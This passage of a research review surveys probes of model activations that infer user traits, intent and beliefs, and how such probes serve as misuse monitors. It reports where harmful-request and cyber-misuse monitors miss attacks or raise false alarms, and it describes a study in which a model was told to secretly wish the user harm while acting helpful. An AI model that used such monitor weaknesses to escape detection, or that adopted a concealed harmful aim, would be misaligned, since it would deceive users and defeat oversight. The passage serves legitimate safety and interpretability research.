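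An explicit instruction about what the user wanted worked almost as well as steering, raising the rate to 93%. A vaguer instruction, to consider what the person was looking for, lowered it to 45%. Kwon suggests that the model took the vaguer instruction as permission to help.

Kwon's study makes a good case that small chat models represent what a user wants from a reply when the message makes it fairly clear. However, the study used only a few dozen sentence templates, and Kwon steered no model above 14 billion parameters. Kwon also probed, but did not steer, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which represented what the user wanted almost perfectly and replied accordingly 78% of the time.

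### Probes for harmful requests

A policy can define which requests are harmful, so researchers have plenty of labelled examples, and probes trained on them often look nearly perfect. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) reproduced these results and then tested the same probes on other data. They trained a classifier on the final layer's activations at the last token, using one collection of harmful prompts and Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The table gives the percentage of prompts classified correctly for two of their seven models.

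| Model and harmful training set | Same collections | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The last two columns contain only harmful prompts, so 0.5% means the probe labeled nearly all of them harmless. In all seven models, every probe caught fewer than half of these prompts.

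To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content, the probes classified 83% to 100% of it correctly. They had evidently learned the form of the prompts more than the meaning. They were also sensitive to individual words, misclassifying as harmful 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (stop a program).

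The choice of training data probably explains much of this. Alpaca consists of instructions and ForbiddenQuestions of questions, so a probe can tell them apart by whether the prompt is a question. It would then classify AdvBench's harmful prompts as harmless, because they are also instructions. Wang and colleagues blame probing itself, because other types of classifier failed in the same way. But they trained those classifiers on the same kind of data, so the comparison doesn't show whether the method or the data caused the failure.

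The language models did much better when asked directly. Three of them classified between 96.5% and 100% of prompts correctly, including those from HarmBench and AdvBench. They could clearly identify these requests as harmful, though perhaps only when asked.

### Better data and a stricter test

Probes for harmful intent can transfer to prompt collections they were not trained on. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted directions to 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca in 12 models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so a classifier that checked only the final punctuation would have scored above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation first. The best method then ranked a random harmful prompt above a random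 harmless one with probability 0.96 on both HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which it had not been trained on. That probability was slightly higher when the harmless prompts only sounded dangerous.

These results and those of Wang and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Llorente-Saguer trained on both harmful and harmless instructions, so sentence form was less of a clue to harmfulness, and used activations from the whole prompt instead of the last token. The studies also used different measures, one based on how prompts rank and the other on a fixed cutoff. If every score is lower by the same amount on a new set of prompts, the ranking stays perfect, but every harmful prompt may fall below the cutoff and be classified as harmless.

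A working monitor needs a cutoff that raises very few false alarms. With the cutoff set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the best method caught 80% of harmful ones on average. If one message in 10,000 were harmful, then among a million messages this monitor would catch 80 of the 100 harmful ones and also flag 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

Llorente-Saguer also found no single "harm direction". The directions fitted to the whole prompt and to the last token were about 73 degrees apart, and deleting the last-token direction hardly affected detection from the whole prompt, so neither is necessarily the one the model uses. Detection worked equally well in versions of the models that others had altered to stop them refusing harmful requests, so, as with the wish for recognition, a model can represent something without acting on it.

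In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) fitted a separate harm direction at each layer of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and scored the last token of each prompt against it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores of harmful prompts stayed near zero for about eight layers and then rose steadily, while those of harmless prompts stayed flat or fluctuated. The rise shows that the two kinds of prompt become easier to separate. It doesn't show that a single quantity builds up inside the model, because each layer's scores use a different direction.

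They then built a classifier that uses seven facts about this curve, such as its final height and the layer at which it first passes a threshold. Trained on one large mixed collection, the classifier had an average F1 score between 84.7 and 89.3 on eight benchmarks, depending on the model. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, and its maximum is 100. The best of four separate safety models averaged 87.8. On a mix of truly harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous, the classifier scored over 90 in every model, much better than the probes of Wang and colleagues.

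Much of that performance was available from the words alone. Mohammad and Bayazıt also tested a classifier on the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined information from different words, and it averaged 79.0 to 84.7. Following the signal through the layers added four to seven points, a real gain but much smaller than the gap between 89 and chance.

### Probes as misuse monitors

AI companies use probes mainly because they are cheap. The model has already computed the activations, so a company can check every message without paying for a second language model to read it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. The researchers' work led to probes that now monitor Gemini as people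 use it.

They saw the same failure to generalise at first. A linear probe that was trained on short prompts and averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, because a small harmful part barely changed the average. The design they chose averages over short stretches of tokens and uses the highest score, and it missed 3% of these attacks. The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same requests.

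| Detector | Ordinary coding requests flagged | Benign security requests flagged | Short attack requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 1.05% | 11.41% | 13.69% |
| Chosen probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 8.58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 8.58% |

The benign security requests include questions about how a well-known data breach happened and requests to check code for vulnerabilities. The chosen probe flagged them almost ten times as often as ordinary coding requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse. Kramár and colleagues accept this in their overall error score, where a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts 50, a missed attack counts 5, and a false alarm on a benign security request counts 2. This weighting is reasonable for a service with many more programmers than security specialists, but it puts most of the burden of false alarms on people with benign security requests,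 whose purpose is easiest to mistake.

Companies can reduce that burden by using the probe only as a first filter. Kramár and colleagues got their lowest error by having Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the 8% of requests on which the probe was least certain, although the margins of error are wide. Anthropic uses a similar arrangement for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long test of it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of the exchanges the probe had sent on. In an earlier comparison, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did.

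Anthropic's probe keeps scoring the conversation while Claude writes its reply, and it was trained on labels for the whole exchange. A high score can therefore mean that Claude has begun to give dangerous help, whatever the user intended. This is useful to a company that wants to stop such help, but it doesn't measure the user's intent.

The newest of these monitors separates the user's part from the model's. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI trained on its own model, Beam. The researchers divided long conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label over a million chunks under a cybersecurity policy. The probe keeps a small running memory across tokens, so its output can depend on earlier messages. With a cutoff meant to flag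 at most 5% of harmless conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful chunks. Kimi K3, a general language model that read the text, caught 72.7%.

Part of that advantage comes from specialisation, because the probe learned from a million labels, whereas Kimi K3 received only a written policy. On single requests outside the probe's usual material, the difference nearly disappeared. The probe caught 78.7% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of harmless security questions, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%.

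### The same words from a defender and an attacker

None of these monitors has to know why a person is asking. To judge purpose, a probe would have to separate people who may send exactly the same message. Bayes' rule, which gave the chance that a chess player is a novice, also limits what any reading of purpose can achieve:

odds(attacker, given the message) = odds(attacker) × P(message | attacker) / P(message | defender)

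Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask about scanning a network is an attacker. If attackers and defenders are equally likely to send a particular message, the best possible estimate is a 0.1% chance that the sender is an attacker. If attackers are three times as likely to send it, the chance rises to only about 0.3%. Reading the model's activations can't improve on these estimates, because identical texts produce identical activations.

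*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) contains examples of this situation, pairing the same query with a benign and a malicious motive. For example, a camper and a malicious user might both ask how to make fire without matches. A probe that receives only the query must give both the same reading.

A user's purpose can be read out when the message reveals it. Each set of prompts in *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) gives one task a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious framing, with the same subject, type of task and level of detail. The sets test how models respond, but they would also test probes much better than comparing AdvBench with Alpaca does, because topic and style no longer reveal the label. Passing this test would still show only that a probe can read the purpose expressed in the prompt. That purpose may be false, since anyone can claim a good one and an attacker has more reason than most to do so.

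The labels have the same limit. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a model assigns intent from the prompt alone, and "malicious" means that the prompt states or strongly implies harm. The paper acknowledges that this judgment is subjective for a request such as "exploit this buffer overflow", and that its classifier labels some arguably dual-use prompts malicious.

People who read only the prompt disagree too. In *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), annotators described what the user was trying to achieve in 1,275 prompts and judged whether each prompt was harmful. On prompts with more than one annotator, agreement on harm was 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators' harm labels matched those of the original dataset for 72% of prompts. Ferrao and colleagues chose prompts that were difficult for a classifier, so agreement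 would be higher on ordinary ones. Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions resembled the human descriptions less than the human descriptions resembled one another. Nobody asked the people who wrote the prompts what they meant, so even perfect agreement would only show that readers interpret a prompt in the same way.

Alfano and colleagues try to take purpose into account. In the scenarios they design for their training data, a technique that both attackers and defenders use, such as network scanning, counts as harmful only if the aim is malicious. But a language model assigns the final labels based on the conversation up to that point, and a chunk gets no label if the model's reasoning could lead to either verdict. Unlabeled chunks are left out of both the training and the 93.1%. They probably include many cases where a defender and an attacker would look alike.

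In one of their examples, an artificial conversation, the user presents destroying a company's billing records as routine work after a contract has ended. The probe flags the request and Kimi K3 doesn't. The probe is right, because the designers wrote the scenario as an attack. But an administrator with permission to wipe an old server could send a very similar message, and only facts outside the conversation, such as who owns the server, would distinguish the two.

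A long record of someone's messages might reveal more than any single one, because weak evidence adds up. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, demonstrated this with text written by an AI model. Amram told the model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should behave helpfully, had it answer everyday moral dilemmas, and removed every answer that looked suspicious. A base model then estimated how probable each answer x was if the writer had the secret desire (A) and if it had none (B). The evidence from k answers is

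Λ = Σᵢ [log P(xᵢ | A) − log P(xᵢ | B)], for i = 1 to k

With 30 answers, this sum ranked a set by the secretly harmful writer above a set by the ordinary one 94% of the time. GPT-4.1 did no better than chance when shown the same answers and asked which writer had produced them. Amram's method uses the base model's output probabilities, not a probe, and it needs a description of the hidden intention in advance. The writer was also a language model following an instruction, and an instruction may affect a model's style much more consistently than a bad purpose affects a person's.

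Security training exercises could provide a test with people. One team attacks a network, another defends it, and the organisers know who is on which side. If both teams used the same assistant, researchers could compare probe readings on requests that match in content, then on whole sessions. However, both teams would have permission for everything they did, so the test would show whether activations reveal a person's role in the exercise, not whether they reveal an intent to harm.

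## Which cues shape the model's view of a user, and does it change during a conversation?

Identical messages produce identical activations, so a model's readings of two users can differ only if their texts differ. One way to find out what a reading depends on is to change a single feature of a message and measure how much the reading changes. *What gives you away*, an informal study posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, did this with 48 neutral messages on everyday subjects such as travel, cooking and money. It used 520 *minimal pairs*, each a message and a copy with one kind of change, such as an added emoji or a typo.

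### One change at a time

The author ran the pairs through Llama-3.2-3B and used probes modelled on those of Chen and colleagues to predict the user's age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood. The table shows how often an edit changed the category a probe predicted.

| Edit | Trait | Pairs in which the category changed |
|---|---|---|
| One emoji | Gender | 15%, always from male to female |
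| One emoji | Socioeconomic status | 25% |
| One emoji | Mood | 50% |
| Luxury word, such as "five-star" | Socioeconomic status | 6 of 10 |
| Budget word, such as "cheapest" | Socioeconomic status | 1 of 16 |
| Typos | Education | 8%, nearly always downwards |
| All lowercase or no punctuation | Education | 7%, downwards |

A single edit that made the grammar more complex raised the education estimate by around 17%. Switching between American and British spelling, or writing "I am" for "I'm", had almost no effect on the estimate of any trait. The spelling and contraction edits are a useful check because a probe that responded to every change in the text would have responded to them too.

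Emoji edits changed the probe's gender reading more than any other kind of edit, and about 18 times as much as a random edit. An emoji in the middle of a message had 89% of the effect of one next to the token where the probe reads, so position explains little of the result. Users' statements about themselves ranked second rather than first, probably because many of them had nothing to do with gender.

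Retraining the probes on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B produced much the same pattern, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 between each model's results and the original ones. The models may share these associations, but the probes for all four were apparently trained on the same invented conversations. If the chatbot that wrote those conversations put more emojis in female users' messages, every probe would link emojis with women, whatever the model under study had inferred. Garg's objection to the original probes, that the invented users' wording reveals their traits, applies here too.

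### The default user

On a neutral question, the gender probe gave a probability of 0.94 that the user was male. It is easier to see how cues combine with this default by using the probe's score before the sigmoid, called the *logit*:

logit = log(p / (1 − p))

The neutral question has a logit of about 2.75, which is a 0.94 probability that the user is male. Adding "as a dad of three" raises the logit to 5.5 (probability 0.996), and adding "as a mum of three" lowers it to 0 (probability 0.50). Both phrases move the logit equally far in the right direction, but the neutral question already scores so strongly male that the mum phrase only brings it to the midpoint. The average emoji moves the logit 0.62 toward female, which would lower the probability only from 0.94 to 0.89, so most messages with an emoji are still classified as male.

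In the study's one test of behaviour, a user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. Adding an emoji changed the reading from 0.88 male to 0.90 female, and the model wrote more about anxiety and reassurance. Steering the activations back towards male, with the emoji still there, removed the emphasis on anxiety. The gender direction evidently affected this reply, but the example is unusual because the emoji moved the score by about 4.2, almost seven times the average.

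A commenter suggested that the male default might come from the probe rather than the model, because the probe's constant b depends on its training data. The author replied that the training data had equal numbers of men and women, but that doesn't rule out the commenter's explanation. If the invented women gave more signs of their gender than the invented men, a probe could classify both correctly by treating any message without such signs as male. The author also asked the model directly, and it answered "male" for 78% of neutral messages, compared with 85% for the probe in the same round of tests. So the model probably leans towards treating users as male, and the probe may exaggerate this.

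Other models and traits have other defaults. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether a user was Black, White or of unknown race. When the message gave no sign of race, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B nearly always answered "White", while GPT-5.2 usually answered "Unknown". A default like this can be a sensible guess if most people who send such messages belong to the group the model assumes. To check, researchers would need messages from real people with known traits, which the LessWrong study didn't have.

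Some readings also mix up the user with other people in the message. "My husband and I" read as slightly more male than "My wife and I", although "I have a husband" read as female. The author thinks the gender of the person mentioned partly carries over to the user. The mood probe has a similar fault. In separate work, the author found that it only partly distinguishes the user's own emotion from the emotional tone of the conversation, so someone who calmly asks for help with a eulogy might get the same reading as someone in mourning.

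### Names, jobs and hobbies

*Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* reduces these problems by training probes only on messages in which users state their gender, race and class. The messages also mention someone with different traits, for example a poor user's rich neighbour, so a probe that reacted only to the word "rich" would fail.

The researchers then tested the probes on users who mentioned only a name, a job or something they liked. In Magistral 24B, the gender probe rated a typical woman's first name as more female than a typical man's 98.9% of the time. For 50 occupations, the gender readings in the three larger models closely followed the share of women in the US workforce, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87. The class readings followed hourly wages less closely, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.70.

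These associations probably come from the training text. OLMo's training text is public, so the researchers could calculate the share of people described in each job who were women. This share had a correlation of 0.80 with OLMo's gender readings for users in the same jobs.

A job is evidence about gender, so a model isn't necessarily wrong to use it. But the probe may not be detecting an inference about the user. "I work as a nanny" may activate the direction for women because "nanny" often appears near female names and pronouns. The training messages taught the probes to ignore a neighbour's stated traits, but the researchers don't report testing a neighbour's job, as in "My neighbour is a nanny".

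GPT-5 refused over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". But when its stored memory mentioned a sport that the probes associated with men, it recommended the stereotypically male job over the other option in 82.7% of cases. It did so less often when the sport was associated with women. The researchers had no access to GPT-5's activations, so they could not check whether an inference about gender caused the difference.

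Tonneau and colleagues show why that check is needed. They signalled a user's race through a name, dialect, earlier conversations or an outright statement, and asked models for medical, salary and legal advice. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5.2 each identified over 99% of Black users from an outright statement, but under 2% from earlier conversations. From African American dialect, Llama-3.1-8B identified only 14.5% and GPT-5.2 only 9.7%. OLMo-2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other models' advice. The wording seems to have affected OLMo-2's advice without any inference about race, or at least any that the model would report.

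Detection rates can be low even though the ranking of names in Magistral is near-perfect, because well-ranked scores can still fall below the cutoff. The same is true of the probes for harmful requests, and here the model's default makes the cutoff harder to reach.

Real conversations contain fewer clear cues. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 34,500 conversations with people who had reported their own traits. The probes generally beat simple baselines in some of the later layers, but their best macro-F1 scores were only about 0.4 with all categories and 0.7 with two balanced categories.

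The topic of a conversation affected the model's advice more than the user's group did. After these conversations, the researchers asked Gemma-3-12B for salary advice. Its recommendations to two people differed by an average of $1,494 when they shared a group and a topic, $1,508 when their groups differed, and $1,678 when their topics differed. Younger users got slightly lower recommendations, partly because they more often talked about looking for a job. An auditor who saw only this gap might conclude that the model had inferred the users' age.

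### When a stereotype outweighs what the user said

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested what happens when users' interests are unusual for the group they say they belong to. Each simulated user opened with a greeting, with or without a statement of their age, gender, race or class. The user then made six rounds of requests about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits that were either neutral or stereotypical of some group. The researchers trained their probes on the greetings alone and included a "no information" category, so a probe didn't have to assign every user to a group.

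When users hadn't stated their race, stereotypically Asian interests raised the share of conversations in which the probe classified the user as Asian from 7.4% to 98.8% in Gemma-2-9B, and from zero to 24.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. Yet when users asked what their race or gender was, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of cases. The age probes on Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child" even in neutral conversations.

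Stating an identity only partly prevented stereotypes from changing the probe's prediction. For non-binary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe on Gemma chose the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of cases and the stated one in 24% to 39%. Llama was the least affected, but the probe on it still chose the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases.

The probes were trained only on greetings, so by the sixth round the text was very unlike their training data. In Gemma, their predictions became more random even in neutral conversations. The answers to indirect questions are therefore an important second source of evidence. One was a request for books or films about people from the user's background. In Gemma, stereotypes that conflicted with the user's stated gender raised mentions of the wrong gender by 8 to 26 percentage points. Neither of the other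 models showed a consistent increase, so the evidence that stereotypes override a stated identity in replies is limited to gender in one model.

To correct the readings, the researchers used the probe's weights to steer the activations towards the group the user had stated. The stated group then had the highest probability in at least 77% of conversations, and in all conversations for many groups. It also appeared more often in the models' answers. At high steering strengths, however, the answers broke down and contained only the group's name.

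This correction works only with information that users have given about themselves. When users had given none, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández steered towards "no information", but answers to indirect questions then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. This is possibly because the probe learned the "no information" category from plain greetings, so its direction may represent a greeting rather than the absence of an assumption about the user.

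### When someone else takes over

An informal project on Llama-3.2-3B tested how fast a probe's reading of the user changes when a different person starts typing. Its author trained age probes on 600 of the Harvard group's invented conversations, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new ones in which the user changed after two messages. In one version the change was announced, for example by a mother introducing herself after her child went to bed. In the other it was unannounced, for example when a child's questions about a teddy bear were followed by a request for a memo about project deadlines.

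When a change of user was announced, the probe switched to the new age group almost at once. Without an announcement, the switch took up to two turns on average, depending on the new user's age, and was always immediate for adolescents. When asked for the user's age group, the model nearly always answered "child", but steering the model towards the correct group improved its answers.

A commenter objected that the probe could be detecting the topic, or the sentence "I think the age of this user is", which the author added before recording the training activations. The commenter also asked for results on conversations unlike the training data. The topic objection is serious because the unannounced switches changed the topic along with the user. A probe that only associates teddy bears with children and deadlines with adults would also change its reading at the switch. One test would be to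 have the mother ask about the teddy bear herself before she asks for the memo. If the probe tracks the user's age rather than the topic, its reading should stay at "adult".

The method of counting turns also favours fast results, because the count stopped the first time the probe gave the right age group, even if it changed back in the next turn. This may also explain why adolescents were recognised immediately, if the probe tends to output "adolescent" when the evidence is mixed. In one unannounced switch from child to adult, the probe still classified the user as an adolescent at the seventh message.

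### What a late reading draws on

If a user reveals something in the first message, a later reading could reflect that message directly or what the model computed in between. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) tested this in Qwen3-8B with common misconceptions, such as that the Great Wall is visible from space. GPT-5-mini played users who believed the claim, rejected it or were unsure. These users talked about something else for three to six turns, then returned to the subject with a neutral question. At the end of that question, a probe identified the user's belief 81.7% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a word-count baseline.

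That baseline is probably too easy to beat. Word counts identified the belief 86.4% of the time from the first message alone. The off-topic turns add irrelevant words that can make word counts less accurate, but the model can still attend to the first message. The probe's 81.7% is therefore good evidence that the information remains available, but not that the model relies on more than the wording.

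The project then blocked attention from the last token to the first message and retrained the probe. Its accuracy fell to between 38% and 40%, close to the one in three expected by chance. A second probe, for whether the claim was true, stayed above 80%. The tokens in between still had access to the first message and could have passed the belief on, but they apparently didn't do so in a form that a linear probe could read. At least in this experiment, the model seems to look up the evidence about its user again when needed instead of keeping a running estimate. Attempts to steer the belief were inconclusive.

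If readings depend on looking back at earlier text, facts that users state early should remain readable as long as they stay in the conversation. In the study of indirect cues, readings of stated traits hardly weakened over five or more turns. In the experiments with stereotypes, the probes on Llama stayed over 90% accurate through six neutral rounds, but the accuracy of the age probe on OLMo fell to 67%.

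A probe can also fail because the meaning of its direction changes. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted a direction that separated true from false answers in Gemma 3 27B. After a user declared an "opposite day" and the model answered accordingly for a few turns, false answers scored as true. A second direction, trained to stay accurate during an opposite day, still flipped for questions about the model's own consciousness after a conversation on that subject, while scores for general science questions largely held. Steering along the same direction also had very different effects at different points in a conversation.

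Lampinen and colleagues did not test directions for user traits, but role-play is also common in conversations with users. If a physicist asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old, a probe trained on opening messages may classify the user as a child when the model is only representing the intended audience.

Many chatbots also keep written notes about their users, which behave differently from activations. In *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026), 12 models updated a user profile over eight rounds. Nine added inferences at a steady rate, and the five that added most removed at most 5% of their earlier entries. The test used only two invented users, and the models were told to preserve earlier entries, so it probably understates how often a model would revise its notes. A profile's influence can still fade during a conversation. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*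 (2026), a stored profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement with the user by 7.0 percentage points at the start of a conversation. After 32,000 tokens of conversation with a user who matched the profile, it added only 1.8 points, perhaps because the conversation had already supplied the same information.

### The same cues in readings of expertise and intent

A user's writing style affects how a model represents their competence, much as it affects how it represents their education. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) had three small models write opening messages from invented users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous", then trained probes to tell competent users from incompetent ones. The probes' F1 scores were between 0.75 and 0.85, better than a word-count baseline. The messages from incompetent users were more informal and used more internet slang.

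These associations also held for text written by real people. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe gave lower competence scores to texts in African American Language than to versions of the same texts in mainstream American English. In 2,000 real conversations, all three models hedged more when the user's first message had a low competence score. Competence here means general ability, not knowledge of a subject, but an expertise probe trained on similar invented users would probably have the same bias. It might well score the cardiologist's hasty phone message as a novice's just because of the lowercase letters and missing apostrophe.

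Language skill is a partial exception, because writing shows it directly. On real conversations, the probes of Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues did best at predicting English proficiency. A question about heart rates shows very little medical knowledge, so a probe for medical expertise has to rely more on style and on its default. Its designers should therefore report its score on a neutral message and give it a "no information" category. If a neutral message scores 94% novice, for example, a score of 80% could mean that the user seems more expert than average.

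The mood probe is the more relevant warning for intent, because an intent probe may make a similar mistake and confuse a violent subject with a violent user. Minimal pairs would help here too. The prompts in *OpenSafeIntent* already keep the task the same and change the purpose. A second set could keep the purpose the same and change only how violent the wording is, which should change the probe's reading of intent much less.

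A user's expertise hardly changes within a conversation, so an estimate of it should add up the evidence from each message, as Amram's test for hidden intentions did. One casual message should then barely change an estimate based on twenty technical ones, whereas a single question could reverse the Python-skill probe's prediction. Repeated habits should count for less than they would in a simple sum, because messages from one person aren't independent: someone who uses one emoji will probably use more. An estimate of intent has to give recent messages more weight, because a user who has spent an hour asking for praise may then want to know what is wrong with their work.

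## When does a probe read the wording and not the model's view of the user?

Adding an emoji or dropping an apostrophe can change a probe's reading of a user, but a program that only counted characters would also react to both changes. A probe's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well such a program does on the same conversations. Garg made this comparison for four well-known probing studies, including the Harvard group's probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

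### The wording baseline and the headroom

Garg places each probe's score between two reference points. The *wording baseline*, also called the floor, is the best score that simple features of the text allow, such as counts of words and of short strings of characters. The *ceiling* is the best score that any method could reach from the full input. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the *normalised score* is the share of it that the probe covers:

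normalised score = (probe − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

A probe scores 0 if it does no better than the word counts, below 0 if it does worse, and 1 if it recovers everything the input reveals.

For a numerical trait T, such as a test score, Garg defines the reference points by how much of the variation in T remains unexplained:

baseline = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

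O stands for the simple features and I for the full input. Suppose the test scores of a chatbot's users have a variance of 100. Among users whose messages have the same word counts, the variance averages 60, so the baseline is 0.40. Among users who sent exactly the same message, it averages 30, so the ceiling is 0.70. A probe that explains 55% of the variance has a normalised score of (0.55 − 0.40) / (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.5. For traits with categories, Garg uses accuracy instead of explained variance.

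No probe can beat the ceiling, and a good enough reader of the text could match any probe, because the activations contain nothing about the user that isn't in the input. Beating the baseline therefore shows only that the model has processed the text in ways that the simple features don't capture. How impressive that is depends on the features. Garg recommends choosing these features before looking at the probe's scores, and trying several increasingly rich sets when no single choice is obvious.

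The headroom between the baseline and the ceiling can disappear in two ways. If users openly state the trait, the baseline rises to the ceiling, and even a perfect probe can't beat the baseline. If their messages contain almost no evidence of the trait, the ceiling drops to the baseline, as with the attacker and the defender who send identical messages.

Garg demonstrated a falling ceiling with small transformers that learned to combine the results of simulated studies, a task for which both reference points have exact values. With noisier data, the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's score also fell, from 0.64 to 0.40, but its normalised score rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower raw score was not evidence that the model's representation had got worse. Likewise, an expertise probe may do worse on one-line questions than on long conversations only because the questions contain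 less evidence of the user's expertise.

### The trait probes against word counts

Nobody knows the true ceiling for the Harvard group's probes, so Garg sets it to 1, which can only lower a positive normalised score. The baseline could be too low, since a cleverer use of the words might raise it, and that error works in the opposite direction. For gender, the better of the two published probes scored 0.94 and the word counts scored 0.92:

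(0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25

Garg's figure is 0.27, calculated from unrounded scores. Even this modest advantage is uncertain, because the probe's score comes from 480 conversations and a difference of 0.02 amounts to about ten of them.

| Trait | Wording baseline (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | Baseline trained on GPT-3.5, tested on Llama-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
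| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Garg's baseline is a linear classifier that uses no language model, only counts of single words, word pairs and strings of two to four characters. All four reading probes, which use activations taken after a prompt about the user, score within the baseline's margin of error, while all four control probes, which use activations taken without that prompt, score below the baseline. A classifier given only the user's messages did about as well as one given the whole conversation, so the clues are in what the invented users wrote.

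This is hardly surprising, given the instructions behind the conversations. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, told the models playing male users, for example, to "make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender". They also took the reading probes' higher accuracy at deeper layers as a sign that the probes weren't just picking up the raw text. But they recorded the activations at the end of a fixed sentence, where the earliest layers have hardly begun to bring in information from the conversation. Accuracy would therefore rise with depth even if the later layers only collected the user's words there.

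Other probes do much better against Garg's baselines. Linear probes on two Llama-2 models explained 88% and 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world, compared with 61% for the spelling of the place names. For places within New York City, the probes explained 22% and 36% and the spelling explained 33%, so the probes add little or nothing there.

Probes for true and false statements show why the choice of test data matters. When Garg trained and tested word-count classifiers on statements that compare two numbers, the classifiers scored up to 0.99, so a probe could hardly do better. But when the classifiers were trained on number comparisons and tested on statements about translations from Spanish, they scored 0.49, no better than chance, while the published probes scored 0.97.

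Garg made a similar change for the user traits, training the baseline on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and testing it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat. The baseline's score fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so it had partly learned GPT-3.5's style. A gender probe that still scored 0.94 on this test would have a normalised score of 0.75. But Garg computed only baselines for these traits, so it is unknown whether the probes' scores would also have fallen.

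A probe can clearly beat word counts when tested on prompts from a different generator. *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* describes probes that distinguish prompts that mention someone's demographic details in passing from prompts that subtly present them as relevant to a decision. On prompts from a different generator, the probes scored 0.93, compared with 0.82 for word counts and about 0.71 for sentence embeddings, where 0.5 is chance. The probes therefore closed roughly 60% of the gap between word counts and a perfect score. However, they detect how a prompt presents a person, not who is typing.

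### What the steering evidence adds

Garg doesn't conclude that Llama-2-Chat lacks a user model. To determine with probes whether it has one, researchers would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the user's trait.

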